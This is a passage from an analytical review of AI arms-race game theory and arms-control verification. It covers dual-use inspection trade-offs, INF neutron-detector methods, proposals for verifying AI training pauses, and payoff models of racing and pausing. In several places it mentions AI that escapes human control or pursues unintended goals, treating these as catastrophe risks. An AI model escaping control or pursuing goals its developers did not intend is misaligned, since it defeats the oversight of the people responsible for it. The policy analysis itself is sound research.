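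The three cases matter because their arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Civilian uses and the "dead zone"

Some weapons need more monitoring than others, and the same inspection can reveal more secrets in one industry than in another. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) traces these differences to two features of a technology. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If the uses are hard to tell apart, outsiders need more monitoring to detect a violation. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. The more widely a state uses it, the more other secrets an inspector may find nearby.

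| | Few, specialised uses | Widely integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to identify** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to identify** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows why the two features need to be considered separately. The same enrichment plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb, so monitoring has to be intrusive. States accept this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In the late 1960s, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no military risk beyond the nuclear programme in the records that Vaynman and Volpe cite.

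Vaynman and Volpe apply the scheme to 24 military technologies, which yield 29 cases because some changed category over time. Technologies that are both hard to identify and widely integrated fall into what they call a "dead zone", which contains five cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Covering every technology avoids picking convenient examples. But five cases are few, Vaynman and Volpe assigned the categories themselves, and states may also refuse to limit widely used technologies simply because they are so valuable.

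Their account of SALT I also differs from the one Vaynman gave with Coe. They agree that satellites helped, but put more weight on the Soviet Union having moved its military missiles into silos while its space rockets still used large open launch sites, which let American analysts tell the two apart. If this is right, better sensors alone may not make an AI agreement possible. Developers might also have to keep permitted and forbidden activities physically separate.

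### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that the features that make a system military may be visible only in its code, and that states will hesitate to show that code because the same methods will be used in many of their weapons and commercial products. They suggest regulating how states behave rather than what they possess, but concede that other states could then respond only after the damage is done. Responding late might be acceptable for a rule on keeping humans involved in military decisions, but it would be little use against a superintelligence that its builders could no longer control.

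AI is not among their 24 technologies, so this is a projection from other cases. They exclude enabling technologies, which only support or improve weapons, and they describe AI as one. One reason they give for the exclusion is that states have little to gain from jointly limiting such technologies. Advocates of a pause on superintelligence believe states have much to gain from jointly limiting AI.

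How hard an agreement is to verify also depends on what it limits. Vaynman and Volpe consider military uses of AI, but a pause on training more capable systems would apply to civilian and military developers alike, so inspectors would not have to establish what a system was for. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles in the 1920s and 1930s, which would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones but would have badly damaged their civilian economies. A pause on AI would likewise make verification easier but give up the civilian benefits of new systems. It would not solve the problem of integration, because a data centre that could train a forbidden system might also hold the records of banks, hospitals and the armed forces.

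### The missile test that kept other secrets

States can reduce the trade-off in several ways. They can appoint a neutral inspector, although the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might distrust one. They can rely on better satellites. Or they can design a measurement that reveals little beyond whether a state is complying, as the INF negotiators did.

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside and came from the same factory. An inspector who opened every canister could have told them apart, but would also have learned the design of a missile the Soviet Union was entitled to keep. Inspectors could instead measure neutrons from the warheads, because these pass through the canister. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe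 how inspectors told the two missiles apart by their neutron signatures. Sandia National Laboratories designed the equipment in the late 1980s, and inspectors later used it under START and New START, the treaties on long-range weapons. At the factory gate, American inspectors also had an X-ray device that measured a missile's second stage through the closed canister.

Neither device removed all suspicion. The Soviets later complained that the X-ray images covered several centimetres more than the treaty allowed. For START, the State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* required inspectors to let the other side buy or examine a sample of each detector before its first use. More recent tests limit the output further. *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023) describes a 2023 exercise at a former military site where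 the instruments showed only the minimum needed and stored no data.

The example supports both Coe and Vaynman's theory and the hope of escaping the trade-off, since the treaty became possible only after negotiators found inspections that revealed less. But the conditions were favourable. Negotiators knew which two missiles they had to tell apart, the missiles differed physically, and American inspectors could watch the gate of a single Soviet factory. The negotiators also accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. According to the National Defense University, the treaty collapsed decades later, after Russia built prohibited missiles and the United States failed to persuade it to comply.

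### What an AI measurement would have to hide

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has nothing comparable to the neutron test. Researchers can't yet examine a system's internal workings and prove to other experts that it will not cause harm. An agreement to pause training would require less, because an inspector would only need to find out whether a developer had done a forbidden training run, without learning several things the developer wants to protect.

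The most valuable of these are the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system. Someone who copies the weights has the system itself, whereas someone who sees a missile still has to build one. An inspector could instead record a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that can't practically be turned back into them. A matching fingerprint later would show that the developer had not altered the file, but not how much training had gone into it, so the inspector would also need evidence from the chips used for training.

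Algorithmic methods are harder to protect. A device could report how much computing a training run used without revealing the code, but the amount of computing is only a rough guide to a system's strength if the methods stay secret. Inspectors of the SS-25 did not face this problem, because nothing in the missile's secret design could turn it into an SS-20.

Military uses of data centres pose a different problem because a centre's records might reveal what its owner's intelligence services are working on. A government would therefore want a check that reported only forbidden training. It might also demand that inspectors stay out of military sites, which would then be the obvious place to hide a violation. The United States suspected Iraq of using Saddam Hussein's palaces this way.

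Finally, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, and a rival could use a full list of data centres to choose targets for bombing or sabotage. Declaring the largest sites would add little to what satellite images already show. Most of the added risk would come from declaring the smaller or hidden sites, which are the ones a rival most needs to know about.

Researchers have proposed privacy-preserving checks on chips that would report compliance without exposing the work. Both sides would have to trust the device, as they did with the neutron detectors, but software is harder to examine than a radiation counter. A hidden flaw in the software could expose far more than a few extra centimetres of an X-ray image, and might let the inspecting side copy the model's weights.

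## Racing with and without knowledge of a rival's progress

In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections are dangerous because a rival may use in a conflict what it learns from them. In a technology race, information can do harm even if nobody plans to attack, because a developer that discovers a rival close behind may drop safety precautions to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early formal model of this problem, and later models of AI races build on it.

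### The cost of caution

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If the winner chose 0.6, there is a 40 percent chance of a disaster, which harms every team equally. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this risk because those teams never finish their AIs.

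A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing to that rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than d below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, overtaking is worth slightly less than s − d to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), since the leader succeeds with probability s and the laggard then receives 1 − e. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

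s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 0.7. With an enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 0.4. If the leader in the second case chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.5 from overtaking and 0.4 from letting the leader win. In equilibrium, the laggard's safety is below the leader's by exactly the size of the lead, at 0 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Although the laggard loses, its willingness to take risks stops the leader from being more careful.

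### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. They draw capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If μ is 4, moving from no precautions to complete safety sets a team back by a quarter of the range of capabilities. If μ is 1, it sets the team back by the entire range.

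When neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the two has an even chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team wins. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(2e). When each team knows only its own capability, x, the same reasoning gives s = x/(1 + e). Safety cannot exceed 1 in either case. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams.

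| Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts corners on safety because it will probably lose otherwise, while a strong team can assume it is ahead and take precautions. A disaster is then likely only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are close together. As μ, the importance of capability, grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/μ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/μ. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge when capability matters a great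 deal.

The row with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1 is an exception, where publishing capabilities reduces the risk from 56 to 42 percent. At that enmity, publishing still lowers the risk until μ reaches about 1.67. Armstrong and colleagues state without qualification in their abstract that more information increases the danger, but they acknowledge the exception later in the paper.

The averages also combine very different races. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the leader is at least 1 ahead in a quarter of races. In those races, public knowledge eliminates the risk because the laggard cannot catch up. In the other three quarters, the average risk of disaster is about 56 percent.

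Armstrong and colleagues argued that complete ignorance was close to the state of AI research at the time, when groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers can't choose to return to that ignorance, so the last two columns are the useful comparison for monitoring.

More competitors usually raise the risk. With public capabilities, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 23 to 45 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can help when μ is high, because the winner of a larger group is less likely to be weak. At a μ of 5, the risk falls from 3 percent to about 1 percent. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), dividing an industry among more firms also shifts its resources towards speed.

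### When the leader can still lose

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck in research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is k higher than its rival's wins with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−mk)],

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.3 wins 57 percent of the time if m is 1, 82 percent if m is 5, and almost always if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues, with the same safety level of d/e for the leader.

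To see the effect of decisiveness, suppose that two states are equally capable, that both know this, and that enmity is 1. Cutting safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4, and winning is worth s. The cut also adds ε/2 of risk, so the two effects balance at s = 2/m. If m is 2 or less, both states choose complete safety. If m is 5, the probability of disaster is 60 percent, and if m is 10, it is 80 percent. Without any luck, disaster is certain, because each state undercuts the other until neither takes precautions.

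Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are unknown or private, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless there is no risk to begin with. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one decided by chance. In a simulation where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness, m, reaches 6, and more dangerous beyond that. At an m of 6, a state with a lead of 0.3 wins about 86 percent of the time.

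The switch happens because the danger under public information comes from near ties. A small cut in safety can settle a near tie when the race is decisive, but it achieves little once luck plays a larger part, so both states quickly become more careful as m falls. Under private information, the danger comes mainly from weak states, whose choices change more slowly as m falls.

The figure of 6 applies only to that simulation. With the same μ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 percent under both conditions as m grows without limit, so the two converge again. The harm disclosure would do in an AI race therefore depends on values that nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when a new technology extends an existing one and low when researchers still have to find an idea that works. By that standard, a race to train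 larger versions of a proven design is more dangerous than a search for a new method. Exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress can also increase the risk, because states act on how decisive they believe the race is.

In another version of the race, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. This is closer to AI, where a developer in second place still trains and releases systems. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. If two states know neither their own nor each other's capability, enmity and μ both equal 1, and luck plays no part, the risk of disaster is 50 percent when only the winner's precautions count and 75 percent when both states' precautions count equally.

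### Missiles, satellites and the bomb

In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as an example of a state taking risks because it wrongly thinks it is behind, and they argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. However, mistaken beliefs can't explain most of the build-up, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning that it was ahead.

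Sputnik is a clearer example of the opposite danger, that learning of a rival's progress can prompt a rush. President Eisenhower had given little priority to the speed of the American satellite programme until Sputnik's launch in October 1957 revealed how far the Soviets had got. The United States then rushed, failed with a launch in December and succeeded in January. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear programme, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and provoked no race. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify this as a contest with a small gap, but that is doubtful because the only rivals they name are the two superpowers.

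Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was achievable, and secrecy and spending increased sharply. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, who observed that the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, continued to take unnecessary risks once Germany was clearly losing the war, so evidence that a rival is unlikely to succeed does not necessarily slow a programme already under way.

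None of these cases measures how safety changed with information, and most of the evidence concerns speed or numbers of weapons. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives more direct evidence about position. Participants' place in a simulated race affected whether they chose unsafe development. Their measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict later unsafe choices once the researchers controlled for position and earlier play. Participants were more careful when the risk to themselves could reach 90 percent, but this risk was private, whereas a disaster in the theoretical models harms everyone.

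### A rival's position and its restraint

Monitors could tell a developer how capable its rival is or whether the rival is holding back. The earlier example shows why these are different, leaving aside how anyone would measure capability. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, racing gives the leader a payoff of 0.6 and the laggard 0.3. Both would gain by agreeing to complete safety, because the leader would still finish first and get 1, and the laggard would get 0.5.

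The laggard could still secretly cut its safety to just under 0.7 and win, which is worth almost 0.7 to it. If it knows the size of the gap, it can work out exactly how much safety to give up. The leader therefore needs evidence of the laggard's precautions as well as knowledge of the gap. Suppose that a leader who detects cheating in time returns to the race, leaving the laggard with 0.3. The detection condition for a pause applies here too, and the required probability of detection is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.3), or one half. The laggard needs no such evidence, because the leader wins with full precautions and has no reason to cheat.

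At an enmity of 1, the laggard gets 0 from the agreement and 0 from the race, so only guaranteed detection would deter it from cheating. The leader would have to offer something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing. If the leader's concessions were worth 0.4 to the laggard in the example, a detection probability of about 43 percent would be enough to deter cheating.

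An agreement that only required developers to exchange test results would reveal their positions without restraining them, which could increase the danger among close rivals in a decisive race. Exchanging results together with verified commitments on precautions or speed would be safer. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also has a drawback, because it makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder to achieve. In practice, information about a rival's compliance is hard to separate from information about its strength, because inspectors who check its training runs will learn something about both unless their devices report only compliance.

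Besides revealing a gap in capabilities, accurate disclosure can correct a government's exaggerated fear of its rivals. These models leave out that benefit because they assume that teams share a correct view of how capabilities are distributed, so teams are not systematically too frightened of each other. Real governments can be, as the American missile estimates show.

### Repeated choices and useful precautions

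In both models the teams choose once, cannot make agreements and cannot respond to what they see. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could have a different role if states could make their behaviour depend on each other's. Two models from 2026 examine this possibility, and in both, monitoring can help restrain a race. Gan's model also includes agreements and paid monitoring.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously. In one version, rivals see a system only when its developer deploys it, so a firm can build a lead internally before the other responds. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Seeing a rival's progress helps in this model because each firm can threaten to race if the other speeds up, which it could not do in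 a game where each player chooses only once.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a separate model in which firms can only continue or stop for good, and learn of a rival's stop after a delay. If the delay is very long, both firms may race until disaster strikes, but if it is short enough, they always stop eventually. When each firm also suspects that the other might never stop, and trust is moderate, shortening the delay can at first make matters worse. Each firm then loses less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Shortening the delay further restores early stopping.

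In both models, firms choose how fast to advance or when to stop, but not how much precaution to take. Safety either improves at a fixed rate or is not modeled separately. The models therefore do not overturn the earlier results, and they cannot represent a developer that keeps to an agreed pace but neglects its precautions.

Another objection, raised by a commenter on the LessWrong page *ai arms race*, is that developers will have to make their systems safe in at least some respects for them to work in the real world. Suppose that the first 0.4 of safety does not slow a team down, because a system is useless without it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can then reach a safety level of 0.7 without falling behind, and the probability of disaster falls from 70 to 30 percent. The strength of this objection depends on how far the precautions that prevent a catastrophe also make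 a product work. A system might need to follow instructions reliably to sell, but its buyers may never test how it behaves when it could escape human control.

The models also assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption and find that a sufficiently terrible disaster can make a pause self-interested. The same change makes racing teams more careful. In the example with an enmity of 1, the leader's safety doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 if a disaster is worth −1 instead of 0. Two exactly equal teams would still take no precautions in a race without luck, however bad the disaster, because the slightest cut in safety would guarantee victory. When luck also affects who wins, fear of disaster restrains them. At a decisiveness of 10, equal states with an enmity of 1 choose a safety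 level of 0.2 if a disaster is worth 0, but complete safety if it is worth −4.

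## Whether a shared risk of catastrophe restrains a race: models that disagree

In the models of racing teams, fear of a catastrophe could make each team more careful. Roussel and colleagues conclude that it could also lead each state to pause out of self-interest. The prospect of mutual destruction gave both superpowers a reason not to attack during the Cold War, and an AI catastrophe would also harm every state. But Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a state has no reason to pause if pausing won't let it escape the danger. The disagreement is mainly about what happens when one state pauses and the other does not.

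### How ruin drops out of the decision

Tan models two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, and do it faster. Let V be the system's value to its owner, I the cost of deploying it, s the probability that it is safe, and D the loss to each state if it is not. If the state that deploys first takes the whole prize, it can expect

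sV − (1 − s)D − I.

The other state gains nothing but suffers the same disaster, so it can expect −(1 − s)D. In comparing the two positions, a state finds the disaster on both sides, where it cancels. Going first is better whenever

V > I/s.

Tan calls I/s the preemption threshold. A state without a rival would consider only whether deployment was worth its risks, so it would wait until V exceeded the survival threshold, [I + (1 − s)D]/s. When V is between the two thresholds, in the "suicide region", a state facing a rival deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

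Suppose that I is 1, s is 0.8, D is 10 and V is 3. Deploying first is worth −0.6 and coming second is worth −2, so the state deploys. If D is 100, the payoffs fall to −18.6 and −20, but going first is still better by 1.4. The preemption threshold is 1.25 in both cases, while the survival threshold rises from 3.75 to 26.25. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region. When the winner takes everything, the region exists for any D above zero as long as safety is imperfect. (The paper states a stricter condition, which does not follow from its own thresholds.)

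Tan assumes that s rises as safety research continues, so both states would gain from more time. But a state that deploys just before its rival gives up almost no safety and wins the prize. Each therefore tries to deploy just before the other, much as the racing teams undercut each other's precautions.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear deterrence rests on a second strike, which is retaliation with weapons that survive an attack. Tan represents a first strike in the same notation. With probability p it destroys the enemy's arsenal and wins V. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and the attacker loses D. The attack costs I, and waiting is worth 0 because peace continues. A first strike is then worthwhile only if V exceeds

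V* = [I + (1 − p)D]/p.

With I equal to 1, the thresholds are as follows.

| Chance that a first strike succeeds | V* if D = 100 | V* if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 112 |
| 50% | 102 | 1,002 |
| 10% | 910 | 9,010 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99,100 |

Having submarines and mobile launchers that an attacker can't find reduces p. With D at 100, a second-strike force that cuts p from 90 to 10 percent raises the threshold about 75-fold. A more damaging war (a higher D) also raises this threshold, but D has no effect on the preemption threshold for AGI.

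The nuclear formula is the survival threshold with p in place of s, so the two cases differ in the value of waiting. A state that refrains from a nuclear strike expects peace, while a state that refrains from deploying AGI expects its rival to deploy. Neither expectation is certain. A nuclear power that believes its enemy is about to attack no longer expects peace if it waits. Schelling worried about this fear of surprise attack.

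### What each state expects of the other

A small change to the AGI model shows how much depends on this. Let r be the probability that the rival deploys if this state waits, and let waiting be worth 0 if the rival also holds back. The threshold for going first becomes

V > [I + (1 − r)(1 − s)D]/s.

This is the preemption threshold if r is 1 and the survival threshold if r is 0. With D at 100 and the other values as before, the threshold is 1.25 when the rival is certain to deploy, 3.75 when the chance that it holds back is 10 percent, and 13.75 when that chance is 50 percent.

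The size of the disaster now matters a great deal. When V is 3 and D is 10, a state does better to wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 70 percent likely to hold back. When D is 100, 7 percent is enough. The game is now the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, which they say requires only a mild preference for mutual restraint. The same payoffs can therefore produce either Tan's race or the restraint that Katzke and Futerman hope for.

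Tan accepts that the model starts late, with the race already under way and the rival's acceleration taken as given. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, by contrast, states choose before the race begins. Cooperation can be stable in that model if the harm from misaligned AGI, meaning AGI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of being first.

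Researchers disagree about whether a race has begun. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued that it had not, because governments had invested little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many leading models for anyone to download. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still find it far from clear that a race is under way, partly because the United States has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. As evidence of a race, Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, which pointed to a plan by the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. None of this evidence shows what either country would do if the other stopped, which is what r measures.

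A state's own conduct also affects r. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that will race whatever happens. That is the case Tan models, so the two papers do not contradict each other on this point.

Restraint can be harder still when a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, because going first then seems to reduce the risk of ruin. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and cites AI company leaders who justify their own haste by pointing to others' carelessness. Suppose a state believes its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent. With D at 5, the preemption threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.625. With D at 10, it falls to zero, so the state would deploy even a system that was worth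 nothing to it. Fear of disaster then speeds up the race, and both states can believe at the same time that their own system is safer.

### When a pause serves each state's own interest

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide once whether to pause or race. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size.
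- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, so W plays the role of enmity in the earlier racing models.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of a safe win. At C = 2, a disaster is worth −2 to both states. (This is not the C of the pausing game.)
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck affects who wins. It is the inverse of decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

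Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ represents only doubt about which state will win.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of extinction are around 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters of that magnitude. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. These answers concern the overall risk from AI, while the 15 percent represents the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, so it is more an assumption than a measurement.

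If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a pausing rival is worth an extra 0.15 of lead. Let b be the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ b(W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1,

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ b(0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1.

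The two states' choices combine into four "worlds". In preemption, both race. In trust, there are two stable outcomes, one where both pause and one where both race. In subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In harmony, both pause. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these values of C for the boundaries between worlds.

| Lead | Frontrunner's chance if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
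|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Subversion appears when the frontrunner's lead is large enough that it stays cautious whatever the laggard does. At a lead of 0.2, a laggard that races while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If C is 2, that gain outweighs the added risk of disaster for the laggard.

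A larger role for luck (σ) or a smaller prize (W) favours a pause. For equal states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Cutting W to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

The 15 percent figure has a less obvious effect because it determines both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it. At 30 percent, equal states can sustain a joint pause once C reaches about 0.6, but neither would pause alone unless C exceeded about 21. At 5 percent, the thresholds are 2.9 and 5.2. So if skipping more precautions also increases speed, a more dangerous race makes an agreement easier to keep but unilateral restraint harder.

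### The effect of one state's restraint

In this model, if only one of two equal states races, the state that pauses still wins 18 percent of the time, and its win is safe. Pausing alone therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. This small reduction is the only benefit, so C has to be very large to justify pausing.

Suppose instead that a pausing state could never beat a racing one. Pausing alone would then leave the risk at 15 percent and give up any chance of winning. The cost of disaster would cancel out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model, so no value of C would justify pausing against a racing rival. Harmony and subversion would disappear, but trust would remain because equal states could still sustain a joint pause once C passed about 2.3.

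The stricter assumption fits a moratorium better, because a country that has stopped development is unlikely to finish first. Roussel and colleagues use "pause" to mean something closer to slow development with full precautions. Their harmony world is therefore weak evidence that states would stop unilaterally. Their trust world is better supported, since it still occurs under the stricter assumption.

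Both models may still understate the effect of one state's restraint, because they fix the racing state's risk in advance. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, the leader skimps on precautions because a competitor is close behind. If that competitor withdrew, the leader could take full precautions and still finish first. The competitor's pause could then remove the danger without a matching pause by the leader, although the competitor would have to accept defeat.

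Whether states race also depends on how they value defeat. If W is 1 and C is 0, losing is as bad as ruin, and equal states always race. But states can still race when ruin is far worse than defeat. In Tan's examples, they do so because neither thinks it can reduce the risk by waiting.

The models also differ on the effect of a limited AI disaster. Tan predicts that such a "warning shot" would not slow the race by itself, since a higher estimate of D leaves the preemption threshold unchanged, and that it could speed up states that trust their own precautions more than their rival's. Roussel and colleagues expect rising fear to make a moratorium more likely. As evidence that fear is growing, they cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. But concern about AI does not establish willingness to give up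 a lead, and Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump's administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the moratorium model for general readers by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, leaves open whether the conditions for a moratorium now hold.

### Whether winning would be decisive

The case for racing assumes that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this assumption, as Katzke and Futerman do, but then question it and adjust the payoffs of an illustrative game as they go.

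| | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers of a race lower the detection probability needed to deter cheating, from one half to one third, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If states also doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage, they value racing alone and mutual restraint equally. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when the benefits of cooperation are added, and each state then needs to be at least one third confident that the other will hold back. This last step is the most debatable, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint partly on the grounds that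 cooperation is feasible, and feasibility affects how likely restraint is more than how much it is worth.

They doubt the decisive advantage partly because it would require a large lead. A system at capability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. That lead would be hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model's weights or train their own systems on its answers. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, well short of what it would take to stop a determined state. Military power also depends on producing large numbers of weapons, which better software does not immediately provide. A rival that expected to lose could resort to sabotage.

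The main counterargument is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, could turn a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such speed would also make it more likely that no state controlled the result. Their answer weakens the case for racing but does not show that a decisive advantage is impossible. The prospect of such rapid improvement could also make rivals more afraid of falling slightly behind.

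Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to complete domination. Tan assumes that the loser of an AGI race has no second strike, yet the United States and China would each still have nuclear forces immediately after the other deployed AGI. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile defence without gaps. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, so the question remains open. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of losing the second strike could make governments quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

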